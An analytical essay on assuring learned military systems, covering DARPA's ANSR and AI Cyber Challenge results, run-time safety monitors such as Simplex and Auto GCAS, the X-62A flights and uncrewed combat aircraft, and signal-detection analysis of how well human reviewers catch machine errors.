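DARPA set up Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) to find out whether combining learning and logic more closely would work better. In its 2022 call, DARPA argued that many of the weaknesses of learned models arise because they cannot use background knowledge and because they treat each set of data as unrelated to the others, although real observations often share a cause. It hypothesised that hybrids able to acquire written knowledge and reason with it would cope with disturbances, generalise to new situations and supply evidence for their own assurance. DARPA considered safety monitors that take over from a failing model insufficient, because frequent takeovers spoil the mission.

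The agency had some grounds for optimism. It cited one hybrid that learned to act through small, checkable programs and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In another study, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of objects' positions and orientations, and accuracy was 30–40% above the baseline in several cases.

DARPA wanted mission performance to be ten times better than that of current systems, and to fall by less than 5% when testers changed a scene, for example by altering the types of objects in it and how they moved. By the end, a soldier would only have to mark an area of a dense city for a drone to survey it and sort what it found into friendly, hostile and neutral. The drone would also carry what DARPA called an "effects payload", with a human on the loop for its release.

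DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the algorithm developers as the University of California's Los Angeles and Berkeley campuses, the University of Central Florida, SRI International, Monash, Carnegie Mellon, Vanderbilt and Collins Aerospace. SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins would also work on assurance. The company Systems & Technology Research would build the test cases, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory would evaluate the results. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* gives the funding as $9.6 million in the 2023 financial year, $14 million in 2024 and $19 million in 2025, with $4 million budgeted for 2026. Its analyst thinks the drop reflects a budget reorganisation and probably also means the programme is close to completion. On the original timetable, the last phase, which includes live exercises, would end around January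 2027.

The early tests took place in a simulated suburb. Keno and colleagues, who built the simulator, generated more than 9,000 variations of two tasks, searching an area for a particular vehicle and searching along a route. They varied the drone's altitude and path, added snow, rain, dust, fog and wind, and degraded the camera image. At first the simulator trained the flight-control software and the image-interpretation software separately. The flight software received the target's exact position as soon as the target came into view, and the image software followed a path guaranteed to pass the target. Training them separately makes faults easier to find, but it leaves out the connection between perception and reasoning, where wrong facts enter the logic.

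Few results had been published by late 2026. DARPA's *ANSR* programme page sets out the hypothesis and a definition of trustworthiness but gives no scores, and SRI describes the aims of its hybrid, TrinityAI, without measurements. The most informative result is for *NEUSIS*, a system built at Monash (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024). It had five minutes to find cars in the simulated suburb from descriptions such as "red SUV", while avoiding keep-out zones. A find counted only if the reported position was within five metres of the true one.

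NEUSIS has three main parts. Learned models, directed by code that a language model writes, find cars and classify their colour and type. A "world model" discards impossible sightings, such as a car high in the air, and combines repeated sightings into probabilities. A rule-based planner then decides where to search next. Cai and colleagues compared several combinations of these parts with standard software.

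| Perception | Planner | World model | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | 29.6% |
| Standard | New | No | 31.7% |
| New | Standard | No | 36.2% |
| New | Standard | Yes | 36.3% |
| New | New | No | 40.3% |
| New | New | Yes | 61.8% |

The new planner added only two percentage points while perception stayed the same, presumably because a drone gains little by flying to the right place if it cannot recognise the car there. The world model made almost no difference with the standard planner but added more than 21 points with the new one, which uses the world model's probabilities to choose where to go. When it found a fourth car, the full system took 135 seconds on average, against 256 for the standard software.

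These gains support the idea that the parts must work together. They are weaker evidence for ANSR's broader hypothesis, because the standard planner was also rule-based and so the experiment did not compare logic with pure learning. The world model started with an accurate map of every wall, tree and road, which an army would seldom have in a city under bombardment. Some of the improvement came from training the classifiers specially on the cars' colours and types. Only about 60% of the sightings in the system's final reports were correct. The system found twice as many targets, which is a good research result but well short of a tenfold increase.

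DARPA has meanwhile started a more basic programme, which Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, presents as exploratory work on "new foundations" for combining learning and reasoning. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated proofs and vetted pieces of logic. One applicant asked whether such proofs would be enough to show explainability or whether teams should plan human studies. DARPA replied that it did not expect teams other than the independent evaluators to plan for ethics-board submissions. A developer could therefore deliver a valid proof without testing whether a soldier can follow it.

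### Software flaws as an easier case

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025, applied the propose-and-check design to a problem with a much better checker. The finalists built systems that had to find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, so they could compare each system's findings with the flaws they had planted.

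The finalists' systems combined language models with older tools. The language models read code, suggested where a flaw might be, proposed inputs that might trigger it and drafted repairs. Program analysis traced how data could move through the code, and fuzzing, a form of automated testing, ran the software on huge numbers of varied inputs and recorded crashes. By DARPA's count, the finalists together found and patched most of the planted flaws. They also found flaws that nobody had planted, and the average cost per task was much lower than that of expert labour.

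The checker explains much of this success. When a language model predicts that a certain message will make a program write outside its allotted memory, the system can send the message and record what happens. A crash or a memory error confirms the flaw, and anyone can repeat the test. The language model can be wrong nineteen times out of twenty and still be useful, because each wrong guess uses only some computing time. A test that causes no crash proves much less, since another input may trigger the flaw. Some serious flaws, such as a missing check on who may read a file, never cause a crash.

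Repairs are harder to confirm. The system can rebuild the program with the patch, resend the message that exposed the flaw and run the project's own tests, but a bad patch can pass these checks. Suppose the program crashes on a 5,000-byte message, and the patch makes it reject every message over 100 bytes. The crash stops, and the tests pass if they use only short messages, but the program now rejects legitimate long ones. A patch can also block one route to a flaw and leave another open, or introduce a new flaw that no test covers. An experienced maintainer would notice some of these problems by reading the patch.

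Most military judgements cannot be tested the way a computer program can, by running it many times in a sealed environment and discarding the failures. An army cannot, for example, fire at an object to find out whether it is a hostile drone. Exact checks are more useful in military tasks that resemble software, such as confirming that a supply plan does not assign the same lorry to two places at once.

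### Which military rules can be written exactly

Rules about distance, time, height and place are the easiest to write. "Do not fire at anything beyond 600 metres" has one meaning, and a program can apply it to a measured distance without judgement. Everyday terms such as "next to" are harder to define. Keno and colleagues define "next to" as closer than a chosen number of metres with nothing blocking the line of sight. The definition is exact once somebody has chosen the number, but 5 metres may suit a car beside a garage and make no sense for two ships.

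Legal terms are harder still because their meaning depends on circumstances. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his animals. His clothes, his location, what he did an hour ago and what he means to do next may all help to decide which. A programmer can write "armed adult within 200 metres of a rocket launcher", and a machine can apply it consistently, but that category differs from the treaty's. The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. To automate that, someone must decide how much doubt is enough and trust a classifier's score to measure it.

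The Protocol's proportionality rule forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Applying it means comparing lives with military advantage, which have no common unit, and the advantage changes with the situation. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage the night before an enemy column crosses it and almost none a week later. A fixed limit, such as no more than two expected civilian deaths, is easy to program, but it can permit an unlawful strike on a trivial target or rule out a lawful strike on a target that is important enough.

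In its call for ANSR, DARPA acknowledged that common-sense knowledge is "intractable to codify" and gave the example of Cyc, a long-running project whose tens of millions of rules were still inadequate for many real tasks. Speranzon likewise accepts that some concepts are better defined from data. Language models have since made it easier to draft many rules, as his own team did for rooms, but someone with legal authority must still decide whether a drafted rule is right. DARPA nevertheless listed rules of engagement, the orders that say when soldiers may use force, among the knowledge a hybrid should reason with. NEUSIS was looking for cars of a given colour and type, a much simpler task than deciding who is a lawful target.

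Exact rules can still help a system comply with the law when they only forbid actions. A machine can follow a rule against firing within 300 metres of any listed hospital without understanding why hospitals are protected. The rule will sometimes block a lawful shot, but that is usually a better error than permitting an unlawful one. A rule that permits fire whenever a person matches a written description risks the worse error, because any gap in the description can get someone killed. Prohibitions have weaknesses too. An enemy who learns of the 300-metre limit can place a launcher inside it, and a clinic that moved into a school last week is not covered until somebody adds it to the list.

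## Safety monitors that override a learned controller

Run-time assurance uses a monitor that checks a controller during operation and switches to a trusted backup when a safety limit is near. The controller can then be a neural network, as long as engineers can verify the monitor and the backup. A program that checks a drone's route before take-off can reject the route and wait for a better one, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup because a bad command may fly it into a hill within seconds.

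### The Simplex architecture

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial led by a US Air Force researcher, describe the common design known as the Simplex architecture. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, requests a command, such as "keep descending". A monitor predicts where that command would lead. A simple backup controller always has a safe command ready, and a switch decides which of the two commands reaches the vehicle. The switching rule, which *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) states in symbols, amounts to this:

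command sent = requested command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise, the backup command

The safe set contains only those states from which the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits. This excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because braking can no longer prevent a crash.

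The switch guarantees that a vehicle that starts in the safe set never leaves it. At each step, the switch lets the requested command through if that command keeps the vehicle in the set. Otherwise, it sends the backup command, which keeps the vehicle in the set by definition. The proof does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can replace the controller without redoing it.

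Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, which leaves little computing to do in flight. For a complicated vehicle, that calculation may be impossible or may leave out many safe states. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during the flight and intervene when the simulated path breaks a limit. This works better in changing surroundings, but the predictions get less accurate the further ahead they run. The simulated path also has to end somewhere the vehicle can stay. A car can stop and a helicopter can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs something like a clear circle to fly round.

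### How high the monitor must act

Consider an aircraft descending at 100 metres a second whose backup manoeuvre can slow the descent by 40 metres a second every second. That is roughly what a 5 g pull-up provides once gravity has taken its share. The height it loses before it levels out is the square of its descent speed divided by twice the deceleration:

100² / (2 × 40) = 125 metres

If the system needs half a second to react, the aircraft falls another 50 metres before it starts to level out. The monitor must therefore act at 175 metres above the ground, plus a margin. At 200 metres a second, the same aircraft needs 500 metres to level out and 100 for the delay, or 600 in total.

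A real recovery gives figures of the same order. EurAsian Times reports that the software in an F-22 took over when the aircraft was 4,520 feet above water, flying at 800 miles an hour with its nose 42 degrees down. The aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water, so it lost about 850 metres of altitude. If it was travelling in the direction its nose pointed, it was descending at about 239 metres a second, and the simple formula with a half-second delay predicts a loss of about 835 metres. The close match is partly luck, because the formula ignores the F-22's own limits and the changing direction of lift during the pull-up.

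The monitor uses the ground height on its map, which may differ from the true height. For a map error of 60 metres, the table shows the aircraft's lowest height above the real ground in the first example, with no margin and with a 60-metre margin.

| Real ground compared with the map | Monitor acts at 175 m on the map | Monitor acts at 235 m on the map |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m higher | Crashes | 0 m, just clears |
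| As mapped | 0 m, just clears | 60 m |
| 60 m lower | 60 m | 120 m |

In the crash, the aircraft is only 115 metres above the ground when the monitor acts. It descends 50 metres during the delay, brakes over the remaining 65, and hits the ground still descending at about 69 metres a second. Every part of the software worked as designed. A margin of 60 metres prevents the crash, but if the map is wrong in the other direction, the monitor takes control 120 metres earlier than necessary.

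### A gentler override

A Simplex monitor does nothing until the last moment and then applies the whole backup manoeuvre. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. Engineers define a quantity *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the vehicle, so that *h* is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. The aim is to keep *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, and the filter does so by permitting only commands that satisfy

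d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function, chosen by the engineers, that is zero when *h* is zero. The vehicle may use up its safety reserve quickly while the reserve is large, but must use it more slowly as the reserve shrinks, and may not use any more once the reserve reaches zero. The filter picks the permitted command nearest to the one the controller requested.

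For the descending aircraft, *h* can be its height minus the height it needs to level out, ignoring the reaction delay. Let α(*h*) be 0.5*h* per second. At 425 metres, the aircraft needs 125 metres to level out, so *h* is 300 metres and may fall by up to 150 metres per second. A steady descent reduces *h* by only 100 metres per second, so the filter lets the command through. At 225 metres, *h* is 100 metres and may fall by only 50 metres per second. If the controller still requests a steady descent, the filter commands a deceleration of 20 metres per second squared. If the controller has already requested a deceleration of 30, the filter changes nothing. At 125 metres, *h* is zero and the filter commands the maximum deceleration of 40.

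*Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a review of the theory, applies the method to cars and to a robot that must walk on stepping stones. The difficult part is finding a suitable *h*. At every point in the safe set, the vehicle must be physically able to carry out at least one permitted command, or the filter will at some point have no usable command to select. This condition is easy to meet for one aircraft moving up and down, but much harder for a fighter that is rolling, turning and losing speed.

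Engineers disagree about which design is better. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a hard switch can chatter, flipping back and forth between controllers, which wears out moving parts. They present barrier filters as a smooth alternative that needs more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) attributes the same chattering to barrier filters and favours Simplex where computers are small and time is short. The disagreement may come partly from implementation, because a filter that is smooth in theory has to run on a computer that updates its commands at intervals.

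### The system that pulls fighters out of dives

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the system as their main example of run-time assurance. The primary controller here is the pilot, but the monitor works the same way whether a person or software is flying.

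Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with the surrounding terrain. It relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. On the F-16, its only manoeuvre is a roll and 5 g pull-up. Engineers can test one fixed manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots recognise it from their training, though a tailored escape path might sometimes be better.

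Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that Auto GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and claims that it can prevent 98% of such crashes. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved.

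Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. A pilot who was already starting to pull up might have survived anyway. There is little such doubt about an unconscious student at 8,000 feet. Even the lower total is strong evidence that a simple monitor can save lives when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. The totals do not show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or how many crashes it failed to prevent.

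### Unnecessary takeovers

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm as its first requirement, not interfering as its second and preventing collisions as its third. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues say this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery when no collision is coming, would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

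A safety monitor's false takeovers can outnumber its real ones because impending crashes are rare. If a pilot would otherwise hit the ground once in 100,000 flights and the monitor pulled up needlessly once in 1,000, there would be 100 false takeovers for every real one.

To find out how late a recovery should start, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their timing and anxiety. The designers decided from the results that a takeover is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

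The 1.5-second window limits how inaccurate the map can be. At a descent of 100 metres a second, the window is 150 metres, so the monitor in the worked example should act between 175 and 325 metres above the real ground. Its margin must protect the aircraft if the map puts the ground too low and avoid nuisance activations if the map puts it too high. It can do both only if the map is accurate to within 75 metres. At a descent of 30 metres a second, the window shrinks to 45 metres and the tolerable error to about 22. Low flying is therefore the hard case. Pilots can select a mode with smaller margins for it, but that mode gives less protection.

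Needless takeovers disrupt a learned controller's mission, which is why DARPA's ANSR programme sought something better than monitors alone. Relying too much on the monitor is also risky. If a monitor prevents 98% of crashes, a pilot who would otherwise crash once in 100,000 flights crashes once in 5 million, but a poor learned controller that would otherwise crash once in 100 flights still crashes once in 5,000. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly say that run-time assurance cannot replace some confidence in the primary controller. They also call it an open question how to include the monitor when training a controller by trial and error. If the monitor corrects every mistake during training, the controller may never learn to avoid them.

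### Learned pilots in a real fighter

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme used learned controllers to fly the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The first flights were in early December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the software went from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in less than three years. By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and, as DefenseScoop (2024) reports, flown the X-62A against a live F-16.

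Over those flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Conventional testing of every version would have taken far longer. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the aircraft's "safety trip system" made the pace possible by letting the team update its agents after a flight and fly them again within hours. This is the practical advantage expected from Simplex, in which the protection around a controller can stay the same when the controller changes. The team also increased the difficulty in stages and, according to Edwards Air Force Base, established safety with defensive manoeuvres first.

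Two human pilots in the cockpit monitored the aircraft and switched between agents. They never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* adds that the agents obeyed all the training rules. In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A as it manoeuvred against a simulated threat, and FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

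These results show that learned software can fly a fighter through demanding manoeuvres with strong protection around it, but they are much weaker evidence of how rarely it would fail. Even if none of the 21 flights needed a pilot to intervene, the true rate of needed interventions could still be as high as about 13% of flights at the usual 95% confidence level. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same system.

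Officials declined to disclose how often the X-62A beat the human-flown F-16. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. That is a fair reason not to treat the flights as a contest, but without the results, outsiders can't judge the agents' skill. The announcements also don't report how often the safety trips disconnected an agent, so readers can't tell whether the pilots never took over because the controller stayed well within its limits or because it relied on automatic protection.

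By July 2026 the Air Force was testing an AI agent in an ordinary F-16 with an added autonomy kit. DARPA (2026) says the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The next stage is combat beyond visual range with several aircraft. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then DARPA programme manager, said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in war and whether it could be trusted.

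### Aircraft with no pilot aboard

The Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics will build the FQ-42A and Anduril the FQ-44A (Military Times, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). The two aircraft first flew in August and October 2025 (AVweb, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*). In June 2026 the Air Force expected to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. By September it planned a fleet of at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026).

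The Air Force is buying the aircraft separately from the software that will fly them. Six companies can compete for the software work, and three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, started first. The Air Force intends to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A government-owned software architecture is meant to let it move programs between aircraft. In February 2026, the Air Force said it had already run government-owned autonomy software on both prototypes.

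A separate monitor is more attractive when the software can be swapped, because the Air Force could keep the monitor when it changed supplier. But the monitor would have to match the airframe. If one aircraft can slow its descent at 40 metres per second squared and another at 30, the first needs 125 metres to level out from the dive in the earlier example and the second needs about 167, so a monitor set for the first would act too late on the second.

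Little is public about the monitors these aircraft will have. The contract announcements call the aircraft "semi-autonomous" but do not specify the limits a monitor will enforce, the backup manoeuvre, or which actions will need a person's approval. DARPA expects human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. A pilot in a nearby F-35 would be a weaker safeguard than the two pilots in the X-62A, who had only one aircraft to watch and could take its controls immediately. The F-35 pilot must also fly her own aircraft, may be under attack, and may lose the radio link.

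### What the guarantee depends on

The proof behind a monitor applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantee is invalid if the real vehicle differs significantly from the model. If battle damage reduced the deceleration in the worked example from 40 metres per second squared to 25, the aircraft would need 200 metres to level out and another 50 for the delay, so a monitor that acts at 235 metres would act too late. Engineers can design for a range of possible errors and disturbances, but a wider range means earlier and more frequent takeovers, and an enemy may cause damage outside any range they choose.

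A safety monitor also needs working sensors. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks the equipment it depends on and must not start a recovery if that equipment has failed. This is sensible when a pilot is aboard and can look out of the window, but on an uncrewed aircraft it may remove the last protection just when the controller is also receiving bad data. GPS jamming can have the same effect as a wrong map. On a 31-degree slope, a position error of 100 metres changes the expected height of the ground by 60 metres.

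Finally, the backup is safe only against the hazards its designers considered. A pull-up avoids the ground but may put the aircraft in the path of another one, or in view of an enemy radar. Circling is a good way to wait over a training range but not near an air-defence battery. Separate monitors can also trigger conflicting manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that responds to the most urgent danger first, so it might avoid a hill by crossing into a forbidden zone. The Air Force has combined ground and mid-air collision avoidance in a single system that looks for a manoeuvre to avoid both. Hobbs and colleagues say that such integration can give better results but takes much more time and money.

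### Why there is no such monitor for lawful targets

Auto GCAS works because height, speed and terrain are measurable and physics predicts how they will change. A monitor to prevent unlawful attacks would need an equivalent *h* that was positive for lawful targets and fell towards zero as an attack came closer to being unlawful. No instrument measures such a quantity, and no equation predicts how it will change. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands can become unlawful to attack within a second, with no gradual change that a monitor could detect.

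Legal categories such as "lawful target" are hard to write as rules, so a designer might have the monitor use the classifier's score for "enemy fighter" instead. The monitor would then depend on the learned model it was supposed to check, and would miss that model's errors. A second sensor might expose some of them, but it can't determine whether an armed man is a lawful target, because the monitor would still need a rule for deciding that.

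The backup action, holding fire, is also a problem. It is often the right default, but if the object is an attacking drone, the soldiers at the depot may die. A pilot loses little when Auto GCAS pulls up a second early, but here an error in either direction can kill people.

Monitors can still enforce physical limits on weapons, such as the depot's 600-metre range limit, regardless of what the classifier outputs. These limits reduce the number of people a wrong identification can harm. Someone still has to judge whether an object on the screen within those limits is a lawful target.

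## What a human check can and cannot catch

When the depot's rule layer recommends firing, the operator has to judge whether the object on her screen is an attacking drone. The classifier has already made the same judgement, so she acts as a second detector. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose analysing such checks with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise.

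The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity from her threshold. Sensitivity is how well she can tell true alarms from false ones. The threshold is how much evidence she needs before she accepts an alarm. True alarms usually come with stronger evidence, such as a clearer outline, but some false ones look just as convincing. With a low threshold she accepts many false alarms, and with a high one she rejects some true ones. Only better sensitivity can reduce both errors at once. Its standard measure is d′:

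d′ = z(share of true alarms accepted) − z(share of false alarms accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means she is guessing.

### One reviewer and 293 alarms

In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, the classifier raised 293 alarms, of which 95 were true and 198 false. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of the true alarms and rejects 70% of the false ones (both rates are invented). She passes on about 86 true alarms and 59 false ones, which raises the share of alarms that are true from 32% to 59%. She also rejects about 10 true alarms.

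Suppose she then starts to defer to the machine and rejects only 30% of the false alarms, so that about 139 get through. If she can still tell true alarms from false ones as well as before but accepts alarms more readily, she will also accept about 99% of the true ones. If she has stopped looking closely, her sensitivity has dropped, and she may accept no more true alarms than before.

| Reviewer (invented rates) | d′ | True alarms accepted | False alarms accepted | Correct share |
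|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Careful | 1.81 | 86 | 59 | 59% |
| Deferential, same sensitivity | 1.81 | 94 | 139 | 40% |
| Deferential, lower sensitivity | 0.76 | 86 | 139 | 38% |

A commander who only counted approvals could hardly tell the two deferential reviewers apart, because one approves 233 alarms and the other 224. But they need different help. A reviewer whose threshold is too low may raise it if she is reminded how often the machine is wrong, while one with poor sensitivity needs better images, more time or more training.

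Overall accuracy can mislead too. The careful reviewer makes 69 mistakes, accepting 59 false alarms and rejecting 10 true ones. Another reviewer might also make 69, by accepting 20 false alarms and rejecting 49 true ones. Both are right 76% of the time, but the first approves about three times as many shots at harmless objects, while the second lets through about five times as many attacks. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises studies that report only accuracy and agreement with the machine, because those measures can miss a shift in the user's threshold caused by how the software presents its advice.

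Reviewing 293 alarms at five minutes each also takes 1,465 minutes, or more than 24 hours. If all the objects pass in one day, three reviewers on eight-hour shifts can't quite finish. At 40 seconds each, the total would fall to about three and a quarter hours, but a 40-second review is unlikely to match the error rates of a five-minute one.

### How readily to accept an alarm

The theory also gives the best threshold. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply it to a person who authorises or aborts an autonomous weapon's attacks. She should accept an alarm if what she sees is at least β times as likely to come from a hostile object as from a harmless one. In the terms of the depot example:

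β = (false alarms ÷ true alarms) × (cost of accepting a false alarm ÷ cost of rejecting a true one)

If the two costs are equal, β is 198 ÷ 95, or about 2.1. For an object picked at random from the 10,000, without an alarm, it would be 99. An alarm therefore justifies asking for less evidence, and *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) makes the same point about alerts in general. Deference becomes a mistake when the reviewer gives an alarm more weight than is justified. With 1,000 hostile objects in 10,000, as in the offensive example, β is about 0.19. At the quiet depot, with 10, it is 21. An operator who moved from the offensive to the depot and kept her old threshold would be about 110 times too lenient.

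A reviewer's error rates also imply a weighting of the two kinds of error. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, as the theory usually assumes, the careful reviewer's rates are the best choice only if rejecting a true alarm is about four times as bad as accepting a false one. For the deferential reviewer, who has the same sensitivity, it would have to be about 27 times as bad. She is in effect treating one missed drone as being as bad as about 27 shots at harmless objects, though nobody at the depot may have decided that it is.

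Douer and Meyer use the model to measure the person's contribution as the share of uncertainty about whether the weapon fires that remains once the machine's classification is known. It is 0 if she approves whatever the machine recommends and 1 if she ignores the machine. The measure falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double hers, and is close to zero when it is more than triple. The person in this model is perfectly rational, so she contributes little because the machine is better, not because she is lazy. Douer and Meyer conclude that broad policies of keeping humans in the loop are misleading. That seems right about her average influence, but a reviewer who changes one decision in a hundred may still be worth having if that change prevents a family from being killed.

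### When person and machine make the same mistake

The model assumes that the person and the machine have uncorrelated information, for example because she uses a camera and it uses radar. At the depot, she looks at the same picture as the classifier. The chance that both are wrong is then

P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given that the machine is wrong)

As with the errors that get past the rule layer, the last term can be much larger than her ordinary error rate. Suppose a test on ordinary pictures shows that she mistakes 5% of harmless objects for drones, and the classifier falsely flags 2% of harmless objects. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.1%, or about 10 of the 9,900 harmless objects, but the careful reviewer accepted 59. Perhaps 52 of the 198 false alarms show blurred shapes that anyone would take for a drone. If she accepts all of those and 5% of the other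 146, the total is 59.

A second reviewer helps much less if he tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If he also accepted 30% of false alarms, and his errors were independent of hers, he would cut the 59 false alarms to about 18, but 52 would remain if he were fooled by the same blurred shapes.

Experiments on rare targets support this caution. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an earlier attempt in which having two people search together did not improve detection. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling judgements usually reduced errors even though the reviewers shared a bias, but pooling did not reduce misses in a condition where individuals already missed more than half of the targets. Majority voting shows why, because if three independent reviewers each miss 30% of targets,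 the majority misses about 22%, but if each misses 60%, the majority misses about 65%.

What a reviewer can catch therefore depends on what she sees.

| Information available to the reviewer | Errors she may catch | Errors she will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Label and score | A label that conflicts with something she knows | A misread picture |
| The classifier's own picture | A misread picture | A blurred or falsified picture |
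| The same database the rules use | A rule applied to the wrong entry | A clinic or flight missing from the database |
| A machine-written summary | A contradiction within the summary | A fact that the software omitted or invented |
| A separate sensor or a call to another unit | Errors in the first source | Errors common to both sources |

Summaries can also make a classifier's mistake harder to catch. If a language model repeats the wrong label in its summary, a hurried reader may think two sources agree. She would have to open the original reports to see that the label came only from the classifier.

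### Attention when faults are rare

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, draws on studies of industrial plants and flight decks to explain why even a well-informed supervisor may fail. She wrote that engineers install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

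More recent experiments show a related problem in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known result by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true effect may be weaker.

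The same habit could cause opposite errors at different posts. At a quiet depot, where nearly all alarms are false, an operator may get so used to dismissing them that she dismisses a real attack. If she is instead checking the advice of a machine that is nearly always right, she may get used to approving everything, including the machine's rare errors. These are inferences from search tasks, in which people look for objects rather than check a machine's advice.

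Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when searchers were told after every picture whether they had been right. Soldiers seldom find out so quickly, so the laboratory figures may overstate the shift in the field. But people who sort objects into categories without feedback can shift the other way and start to include doubtful cases as clear ones become rarer, so soldiers on a quiet front could start to mistake birds for drones.

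*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to supervising a machine. Thirty-six people used an AI agent to write short programs. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had spent about 6 minutes on those tasks, compared with 11 on the tasks where they succeeded. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but regular users of AI agents did no better than occasional ones.

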